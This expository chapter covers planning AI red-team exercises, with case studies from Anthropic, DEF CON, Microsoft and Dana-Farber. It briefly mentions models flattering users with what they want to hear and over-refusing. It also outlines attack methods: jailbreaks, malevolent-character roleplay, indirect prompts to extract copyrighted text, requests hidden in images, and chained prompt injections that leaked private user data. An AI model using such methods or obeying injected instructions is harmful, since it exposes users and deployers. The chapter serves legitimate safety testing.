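# Designing AI red-team exercises: objectives, teams and scenarios

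## What an AI red-team exercise is

An AI red-team exercise is a planned, authorised attempt to make an AI system fail or do harm, to learn about its weaknesses. The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, members of the public or other AI programs. The results should inform a decision, usually whether to release the system or what to fix first.

A 2023 US executive order described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that such wording does not settle which flaws count or who should look for them. They compared six early exercises and found aims ranging from national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *AI Red Teaming*, limits the term to evaluation by third parties. That would exclude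 in-house work such as Microsoft's red teaming of more than 100 of its generative AI products, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Common usage includes both in-house and third-party testing.

The testers attack the target system, which may be a bare model or a whole product. The model is usually a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to reply to what a user types (the prompt). A product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, combines a model with ordinary software and connects it to data, tools and users. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending email or running code, so its failures can include harmful actions as well as harmful text. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful output or action, such as training the model to refuse,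 filters or a human reviewer.

Two kinds of attack are very common. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its safety policies forbid. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

### One exercise from concern to repair

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of an early exercise at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers were concerned that language models could produce abuse, leak personal details, spread falsehoods and cause other harms. Their objective, meaning the question the exercise had to answer, was the narrower one of whether certain safeguards make a chat assistant harder to provoke into harmful output, and whether the answer changes as the model grows. They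 prepared models in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size had one version with no safeguard and another with a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Two more versions of each would come out of the exercise itself.

The instructions told testers to "make the AI behave badly" and offered a short list of sample topics. Testers had to write down their plan before each attack, keep to one topic and avoid obvious profanity. These rules of engagement, or limits on what testers may do, were light. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on each tester's own judgment. They also warned testers about upsetting content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate.

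The team consisted of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

A threat scenario specifies an actor, a goal, a means of access, a course of action and a resulting harm. This exercise had only a rudimentary one, in which someone at a chat window wants to provoke the assistant. The researchers controlled the test conditions more carefully. They assigned models at random and did not tell testers which one they were using. Conversations usually lasted four exchanges or fewer. At each turn the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced a large set of labelled pairs.

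Testers rated their own attempts from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% succeeded. This kind of figure is now called an attack success rate. Because the attacker was also the judge (the person or system that decides whether an output counts as a failure), the researchers had three other people review each of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement was poor to fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

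The researchers then used the labelled pairs to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness. One new safeguard had the assistant draft sixteen replies and kept the two with the best scores. The other retrained the assistant to earn high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Testers attacked both versions. The filtered assistant was the hardest to provoke at any size, partly because it avoided answering questions. By the scoring model's measure, larger versions of the retrained assistant were harder to provoke, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. That difference matters because the retrained assistant had been trained to score well on that same model. Both safeguards still let some harmful replies through.

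Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks recorded in the exercise, but the exercise's coverage (how much of the range of harms, users and uses it examined) had clear gaps. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models were trained partly on Python. In informal experiments, Anthropic staff found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character worked well as an attack, but the published set did not include it. The researchers could not tell whether the crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about making drugs or explosives.

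Other exercises fill such gaps with different kinds of testers. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team in their six cases: crowds like this one, experts in a field such as medicine or law, and automated attackers, which are language models used to attack other language models.

A finding is a documented failure, together with the conditions under which it occurred. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that an organisation must track its findings, rank them by risk, fix what it can and check that the fixes cause no new problems. They consider an exercise without these steps only a performance. Anthropic's exercise included them, at least for the models it tested.

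### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US government, ran simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union, to make planners face an opponent who did not share their assumptions.

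In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, having independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. Private firms followed in the 1990s by hiring "tiger teams". The meaning of red-teaming became fairly settled. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes it as people with offensive hacking skills trying to gain unauthorised access to a specific target.

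Red-teaming spread quickly with language models, and its meaning became less clear. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted the largest public exercise at that time. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages over two and a half days, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to describe an invented landmark as real or to make an arithmetic error. Independent judges reviewed the submissions and awarded points.

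The purpose was partly political. The organisers built the challenges around the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and wanted people from outside the industry to take part in testing. The scale appealed to the companies. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," an Anthropic policy official says in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the organisers would give the companies the data to help them improve their models.

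The event was a poor way to compare companies. According to the organisers' later report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the vendors. Some had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with extra layers of protection. The time limit was another weakness. Feffer and colleagues observe that crowds with limited time tend to focus on failures that are easy to produce, so harder risks may not be tested at all.

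### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

One result from Anthropic's exercise shows why a company might use human attackers even when it already has a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Earlier tests with stock prompts had suggested that the second version of the assistant, which had examples of good conversation in its prompt, was much less toxic than the plain model, but it did no better than the plain model against live testers. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the stock prompts were less adversarial than a person who reads the reply and tries again.

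A benchmark gives every system the same questions, which makes its scores much easier to compare than red-team results. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) cautions that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean that a company has widened its testing.

The closest equivalent in computer security is a penetration test, in which specialists try to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a particular computer system. In the older sense of red teaming, the team first models the adversary, then works out which weaknesses that adversary would target. Much of what is called AI red teaming fits neither description. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports that some experts consider attacking a chatbot through its prompts closer to stress-testing software.

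An audit checks a system or an organisation against written criteria. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier security writers that people may share less about possible weaknesses if they mistake a red-team exercise for an audit. This is plausible, since people are often reluctant to report faults to an inspector.

| Activity | What it takes in | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed questions, the same for every system | How systems compare on those questions |
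| Penetration test | The technical defences of one computer system | Whether a skilled intruder can get in by the routes tried |
| Audit | Records, controls and practices, set against written criteria | Whether the system or its owner meets the criteria |
| Red-team exercise | A target system facing testers who adapt to its responses | That particular failures can happen, and under what conditions |

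A red-team exercise does not show that a system is safe, even if it finds no failures. It also does not show how often ordinary users will meet the failures it does find. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends pairing the exercise with field testing, which looks at regular use, to answer that second question.

### What carries over from computer security

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared AI red teaming with computer-security red teaming in its 2025 report *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, restates the results and argues from them. The comparison covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the computer-security kind. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no security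 paper did. None of the AI papers described the stage before an attack, when testers and the system's owner agree on goals and limits. According to *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, the security vendor Adversa AI's summary of the report, 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at prompts typed directly into the model. These figures cover only published work, and companies do not publish everything they do.

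Sinha and colleagues think AI testers should borrow four things: written rules of engagement, explicit models of realistic attackers, orderly disclosure of flaws to those who can fix them, and well-maintained shared tools. They give the most concrete argument for disclosure. Researchers told OpenAI they could extract training data from its models, and the company fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A formal channel for such warnings came late. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* announced an open-source platform, built with the university's help, for reporting AI flaws and coordinating the response.

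Sinha and colleagues defend merging AI red-teaming with security red-teaming because attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the software around it. Opponents of the merger hold that AI differs in kind from other software, and that the habits of computer security will impose the wrong structure on a young field. The case for merging seems right for products and agents. It is less persuasive for harms that involve no break-in, and Sinha and colleagues themselves advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists where the harm is psychological or social.

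A programmer can often close a security hole with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have tried for over a decade to defend image classifiers against images doctored to fool them, with little progress. Conventional security has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. In both fields, the practical response is to block the known attacks and add further layers of defence around the part that cannot be trusted.

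A language model's outputs also vary more than those of conventional software, which normally gives the same output for the same input. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a single refusal proves little, and a tester who reports a failure needs to say how many attempts it took.

Whether a model's output counts as a failure can be a matter of judgement, unlike whether an intruder reached a database. One challenge at DEF CON was to make a model assert that some groups of people are worth less than others, and a participant got one to rate doctors above other professions. CyberScoop reports that the judges disagreed. Some thought the model was describing the profession's value to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it was ranking people, since who gets to be a doctor is not random.

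Finally, a model may fail without an attacker. The organisers' report on DEF CON found that the most effective tricks were hard to tell from ordinary use, and that people who mention their own views can lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, went to the event to see what a student in Oklahoma might learn about the state's past. Without using any tricks, he asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in the state's early history. The answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist Jim Crow laws.

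## Setting the objective

People who plan a red-team exercise usually start from a concern, for example that a chatbot will leak customers' data. They then have to turn the concern into a question that testers can answer, and connect the answer to a decision. Early exercises often did only part of this. In the six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, broad aims were more common than specific ones. The developers kept their aims broad because nobody can list every way a model might fail, and they hoped that testers who could choose what to try would explore many different risks. Testers did not always do so, particularly when they were short of time.

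All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Releasing the model may have been the right decision every time, but outsiders have trouble judging this because the developers often gave few details of their repairs and had no common standard for reporting whether the repairs worked.

Detailed instructions steer testers towards what the planners already suspect, while very loose ones can produce findings with little bearing on how people use the system. Feffer and colleagues do not conclude that every exercise should be narrow, and instead propose a bank of questions for planners to work through before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, planners record which version of the model they will test, its safeguards, which weakness they are looking for and why they chose it over others, how much risk they would accept, and how they will judge success.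 During the exercise, they record who is on the team and whether the testers' resources resemble a real attacker's. Afterwards, they record the cost, who will read the reports, who must fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes.

Feffer and colleagues offer the question bank as a starting point and leave its evaluation to later work. The bank is a good checklist for keeping records, but it has no question about which decision the results will inform. Planners do best to settle that first.

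### From "find harmful outputs" to a testable question

Suppose a manager at a bank asks a team to "find harmful outputs" from its customer-service chatbot. The testers could spend a month collecting hundreds of rude or false replies that don't help anyone make a decision. So the planners ask what the bank has to decide. The bank wants to let the chatbot look up balances and recent transactions, and it must choose whether to turn this on for all customers in June. Rude replies matter much less for that decision.

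Next the planners describe what the system can do and who will use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give two reasons, both from Microsoft's own exercises. A small model may be unable to read an encoded message, so testing it with encoded attacks would waste time. A given model also poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. The bank's system includes a model, a filter and a connection to the account database. Its users are logged-in customers, some of them confused or angry, and occasionally a thief with a stolen password.

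The planners can now choose which harm to test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests writing a starting hypothesis for each area of testing in the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the bank, one answer is that someone logged in to one account could obtain another customer's account data, harming that customer.

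Failure is easier to define for some harms than for others. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by whether people would agree that the outputs under study were harmful. Sixty-nine papers covered only harms that people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that nobody would accept from a working system, such as leaks of private information. Fourteen covered both sorts and two covered neither. The bank's harm is undisputed, but it still needs a careful definition. The planners fill the database with invented customers and count a failure whenever a reply contains a name, balance or transaction from someone else's account. A made-up balance that matches no account is worth logging as a fault, but it doesn't count as a leak.

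The objective must also state how much effort the testers will spend and when they will stop, because a result of "no failures" can't be interpreted without knowing the effort behind it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources, and that the number of attack rounds can change the outcome. The bank settles on six testers for five days. It will stop early if a second tester can reproduce a leak, since one leak is enough to settle the June decision. If it also wanted a full list of leaks to repair, it should let the testers continue.

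Last, the planners write down what result would change the decision. They should do this before testing starts, because people with a launch date and a disappointing result will find reasons to call the result tolerable. Several large AI developers do something similar for severe risks. They name capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability, for instance at helping to develop biological weapons, and then test for them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published frontier AI safety policies. Every policy that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, studied for the first edition in 2024 used capability thresholds.

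The bank's objective now reads:

> Can someone logged in to one test account get the chatbot to reveal another test customer's name, balance or transactions, using only the chat window? Six testers will try for five days. If they find a leak that a second tester can reproduce, we will postpone the June launch. If they don't, the feature will go to a small group of customers first.

The bank cannot learn from this whether the chatbot misstates fees or gives dangerous advice to someone in debt, so it needs separate objectives for those concerns.

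### A single narrow objective: copyright at a cancer hospital

*Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with an unusually narrow aim. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston wanted to know whether its staff chat tool, which runs on OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud service, would reproduce copyrighted text. The institute had a contractual reason to test this, because Microsoft protects customers of the service against copyright claims only if they configure it in certain ways and test it.

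On 18 November 2024, 42 people from hospitals, universities, companies and government spent two hours trying to make it do so. They worked in four teams of about ten, each mixing professions and career stages. They tested the live tool with its ordinary safeguards on, and the institute's AI governance committee suspended the usual rules of use for the event. The organisers chose the material in advance, looking for works with a clear copyright status that were probably in the models' training data. They picked two famous novels, two paywalled news articles and two scientific papers, and added hospital records from a restricted-access research database.

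| Material | Result across 156 recorded attempts |
|---|---|
| Novels | 23% of attempts produced exact text, all of it dedications or single sentences |
| News articles | No text reproduced; the tool refused every direct request |
| Scientific papers | No text or figures reproduced, only summaries |
| Clinical notes | No exact extracts; the tool reworded the notes (67%) or refused on privacy grounds (33%) |

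Direct requests for the novels often failed, but indirect requests that first built up some context worked better. Wen and colleagues suspect that the safeguards respond more to keywords than to the user's intent. Since January 2025, the tool's system prompt has included an instruction, added by the institute, to avoid copyright infringement.

The narrow objective made replies easy to judge and allowed a repair within two hours. Anyone can check whether two passages match, so the teams had little to argue about except one near-quotation from a novel. But the percentages are less reliable than they look. Wen and colleagues do not give the number of attempts for each kind of material, so the 23% may rest on a few dozen. The zero for news comes from only two articles, which the models may not have memorised. The clinical notes tested privacy more than copyright.

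The exercise also lacked the last step in the bank's list. Wen and colleagues don't mention the institute agreeing beforehand on what level of copying would be unacceptable, and they report no second round of attacks on the repaired tool. The added sentence of instruction, which they call a first step, may not stop indirect requests, since these had already got past the existing safeguards.

### How the purpose changes the design

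The Dana-Farber exercise tested safeguards that were already in place. Other exercises look for failures nobody has thought of, or try to find out how much a model could help someone planning an attack. These purposes call for different designs.

| Purpose | What to test | How to direct the testers | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover unknown failures | A new model or feature, sometimes before it has safeguards | Loosely, with varied testers | Descriptions of new kinds of failure |
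| Stress a known safeguard | The version that users will get | Towards getting past that safeguard | Ways around it, to repair and retry |
| Measure a dangerous capability | The most capable version, with the fewest safeguards | Through set tasks, with expert help and good tools | A result to compare with a threshold |
| Produce test cases | A version close to those that later tests will cover | Through a fixed form for each finding | Labelled examples |
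| Meet a legal duty or earn public trust | The version for release | Within a published scope, with independent testers | A record that outsiders can inspect |

Human testers have the clearest advantage over a benchmark when the objective is discovery, because a benchmark can only contain questions that someone thought to ask. When outside testers tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions for this kind of work. Testing a model before it has safeguards shows what it can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time the company finishes the product.

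A safeguard test should use the finished version of the system. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get sexual images past its defences by asking for harmless things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Microsoft's testers similarly found that a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the request was part of an image.

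When the objective is to measure a capability, testers want as few refusals as possible, because a refusal hides what the model knows. They also need to work hard to get good answers, since a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Finally, they need a baseline to compare the results against. OpenAI's sample questions for the natural sciences cover where the model meaningfully changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise that a task requires. Scientists who tested the company's o1 models, for example, assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

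If the company wants test cases, how testers record their findings matters more than usual. OpenAI generally asks testers to record each finding in a set format, which may include the exact prompt and reply, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Staff can then turn the findings into automated tests for later models. But Ahmad and colleagues note that a form leading testers through specific tasks gives them less room to explore than an ordinary chat window.

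Public trust depends on who does the testing and what they are free to say. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Feffer and colleagues write that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders might, but often have no power to block it. They also want reports to name the important risks that a team knowingly left untested. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes broad support for large public exercises run by third parties, but few attempts to hold them.

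One exercise can serve two of these purposes if the planners keep the results separate and don't use a number from one as evidence for the other. For instance, a high attack success rate against a model without safeguards does not measure the vulnerability of the product that customers will use.

### Starting from uses, harms or attackers

Once they know the purpose of the exercise, some planners start by listing what people will do with the system and asking how each use could go wrong. This helps find failures that involve no attacker, such as bad advice given to a customer who asked a sincere question. It tends to miss deliberate abuse, and it covers only the uses that the planners can imagine. *Reality Check* recommends bringing in members of the public to find "off-label" uses that experts may not anticipate, including those that only come up in another language or culture.

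Others begin with the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise choosing possible real-world impacts first and then working backwards to how an adversary could cause them, because this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack technique. A beginners' guide published in Indicator, by a practitioner who built a red team at Google, also recommends defining the harms first and then inventing the people who might cause them. The weakness of this approach is that a list of harms includes only those somebody has already named. Microsoft's team faced this problem when newer models seemed more persuasive than existing chatbots. The team had no ready-made test for persuasiveness, so it connected a model to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam.

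Security specialists, including Sinha and colleagues, prefer to start with the attacker. This stops testers from assuming resources that no real attacker would have. But this approach can easily overlook ordinary users, and planners may imagine an attacker who is too clever. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 fraudulent web pages that had apparently evaded an AI detector. The fraudsters had used simple tricks such as stretching or cropping a logo.

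For a decision about release, planners would probably do best to start with the possible harms, since the decision is about harm. They can then ask which everyday uses might lead to each harm and who might want to cause it. Microsoft's scheme for describing threats covers both cases, because the person involved may be a scammer or a typical user.

### The model or the whole system

A more basic criticism is that most exercises test the wrong thing. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. They say that testing the model alone will miss many failures, because these come from earlier decisions or from the way a model, its users and an organisation affect one another.

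They would have red teams work at every stage of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At deployment, it would check that a failed update does not bring down the whole service, and at retirement, it would look at what happens to stored data. Attacks on the model would continue as a smaller part of the work, and each kind of testing would inform the other. They also recommend watching for changes in behaviour after release and studying risks that appear only when several AI agents interact.

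Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-team exercises are too narrow, but they do not survey any. Their complaint fits the published research better than it fits at least one large company. Most of the AI papers in the Software Engineering Institute's comparison looked only at prompts typed into a model. Microsoft's team, however, had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, on finished applications as well as bare models. In one of them, testers used a series of prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, get the model to write a program that ran them, and extract private user data. Nobody would have found this attack by testing the model on its own.

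Bullwinkel and colleagues largely agree with the critics on the choice of target. They warn that attacks that work on a bare model may not work against the product, and that testers who ignore filters and databases will miss weaknesses an attacker could use. For example, testing the bank's chatbot model alone could not have leaked the account data, because that data is in the database.

The proposal to cover the whole life cycle is harder to turn into an objective. Whether a problem needs AI is a good question for managers to ask in a design review, but a tester cannot answer it by attacking the system, and it has no obvious failure to count or point at which to stop. Other stages do produce testable questions, such as whether an outsider can tamper with the training data or recover old conversations from the backups of a retired system. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan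 needs tools that do not yet exist and a good deal of coordination between departments, and that methods from computer security may not suit systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

### What European law requires

Some developers must test their models by law. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to disclose red-team results, but the Trump administration rolled this back, according to Indicator. The European Union has kept its requirement. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health, security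 or fundamental rights. The duty therefore falls on a small number of companies, which would not normally include a bank that buys a model for its chatbot.

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gao, 2026), but it did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal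 requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the providers that article covers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Article 55 does not describe an exercise. A voluntary code, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, gives more detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means".

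Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must include some open-ended testing. They must also be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as a real malicious actor could be, and test the model with tools like those it will have in use. Testing with these tools goes some way towards the whole-system testing that Majumdar and colleagues want. The chapter lists red teaming as one example of a suitable method, alongside benchmarks and simulations.

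The chapter also requires companies to set criteria for what is acceptable for each risk, as the bank did in the last step of its planning. The criteria must include a safety margin, and companies may release the model only if it meets them. For the four named risks, the criteria must be measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The companies choose the levels themselves. They also decide which further risks count as systemic, how many testers to use and for how long, and what counts as a failure. But they must justify their criteria in a document that the AI Office can read in full. The office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it is not yet clear how lenient a threshold it will accept.

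## Writing the instructions testers receive

A tester who read only the bank's objective would not know which account to use, what to write down or whether attacking the login page is allowed, so the instructions have to cover these points. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* lists what the instructions could include: the purpose of the round, the product and how to access it, the kinds of problem to look for, how long to spend, how to record results and whom to ask. Ahmad and colleagues would add the safeguards already in place and the model's known strengths and weaknesses.

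For the bank, the instructions might read:

> Log in as test customer A. Using only the chat window, try to get the chatbot to show you another test customer's name, balance or transactions. All the customers are invented. You have five days. Try what a curious customer or a thief with a stolen password would try, and switch approaches when one stops working. Do not attack the login page or the database directly. Save every conversation. If you see what looks like another customer's data, copy the exact messages into the shared sheet and tell the coordinator, who will ask a second tester to repeat them. Report the data even if you can't tell whether the chatbot made it up.

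This text leaves out the part of the objective about postponing the June launch. Testers don't need it, and they might hold back if they work alongside people who are waiting for the launch.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

In a 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers. They found that the instructions vary on thirteen dimensions.

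| What it concerns | Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Domain specificity | Any bad behaviour at all, to one field such as medicine |
| | Definitions of harm | None, to a list of categories with criteria for each |
| | Examples | None, to complete worked attacks |
| | Length | One line, to more than 500 words |
| Who tests what | Expertise | Anyone, to licensed professionals |
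| | Target and access | A chat window on a text model, to direct programming access to a working agent |
| | Role | Attacking only, to attacking, judging and reporting |
| | Synchronisation | Everyone in one room, to solo work at any hour |
| Limits | Activity guidelines | A list of forbidden actions, to an order to ignore ethics |
| | Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks for people; often a fixed number of attempts for programs |
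| Results and rewards | Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, to a score that guides the next attempt |
| | Structure of reports | Free notes, to a fixed template |
| | Incentives | A flat fee, prize money or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Instructions can vary widely in length and detail. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul to draw out chatbots' prejudices about such graduates. Their instructions ran to 73 words, with hint cards for anyone who got stuck. The competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which the UK AI Security Institute sponsored, gave entrants 373 words of instructions, including defined categories of bad behaviour and detailed rules.

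Instructions for human testers usually open with a goal, may suggest topics and often list things not to do. Planners more often give an automated attacker a role to play and tell it that no ethical limits apply, possibly because its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Instructions for human testers also name a particular field more often, which makes sense if the planners recruited them for their knowledge of it.

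### An experiment on wording

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether differences like these change what an exercise finds. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises: the two above, Anthropic's from 2022, one from Meta that asked crowdworkers to draw offensive language out of a chatbot, and one for security professionals attacking a working organisation's network. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of risk (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in all. In the physical harm domain, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making a particular poison.

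A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read each set and wrote 100 attacks. The researchers refined them with a published method that scores the target's replies and rewrites the attack. The targets were five models with freely downloadable weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

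| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of adding detail differed between domains, which the averages don't show. As detail increased, the attack success rate fell for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and for loss of autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%). For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks based on the broad version of physical harm succeeded, but only about 5% did once the instructions named loss of life. The researchers think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals in a well-guarded model, while vaguer requests avoid them.

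To explain the effect of length, the researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones give it material to work with, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. This is a guess made after seeing the results. Short instructions had a slightly lower raw success rate than long ones but did better once the analysis allowed for the other factors.

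The researchers compared the effects of changing the domain and changing the target model. On average, a different domain shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and a different model by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeeded initially, increases of that size would bring the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

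That conclusion depends on which models they compared. When they added a leading commercial model as a sixth target, the differences between models grew so much that the same calculation gives a shift by a factor of about 5.7. Changing the domain also changes more than the wording, because a model may have better defences against one kind of harm than another. Changing the template, which is closer to a pure change of wording, shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.16.

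The study is also limited because its attackers were models, and the main one was often clumsy. Given Meta's template, it wrote some opening prompts that only mentioned feeling down. When asked to provoke copyright violations, it requested a stanza by Edgar Allan Poe, whose work has long been out of copyright. A person would probably interpret the same instructions more sensibly, though people also get bored and misunderstand. The researchers say that simulations cannot replace studies of human testers.

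The researchers assigned the domain and the level of detail, but they only observed the effects of length, examples and definitions. Examples and definitions came with the original templates, and only Meta's and the UK competition's included definitions, so the figures for definitions come from comparing two templates with the other three. Meta's template also included rules to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under about 30 words, and either could have lowered the success rate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, the effects of level of detail and length persisted, but the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant unless they dropped the adjustment for differences between templates.

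The effect of the level of detail is also hard to isolate, because the versions could differ in topic. In the autonomy domain, the broad version concerned people's control over their own decisions, while the middle one concerned copyright. Finally, one model judged every output, so any leniency towards a particular kind of harm would affect the results throughout. The researchers acknowledge that another judge could have produced completely different rates.

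The experiment gives planners good reason to publish their instructions with their results and to test two versions of the instructions in a small pilot. The evidence is too limited to support a general rule, such as leaving out definitions.

### Definitions for judges, examples for testers

In the experiment, only the attackers received the definitions, while the judge used the same scoring guide throughout. The lower success rate with definitions therefore doesn't contradict the usual advice that judges need agreed definitions of harm. The definitions may have narrowed the attackers' ideas, or led them to write requests that the targets recognised and refused.

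A judge's only task is to decide consistently whether an attack worked. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, found that judges sometimes disagreed because they read the instructions differently. For instance, they disagreed over whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules.

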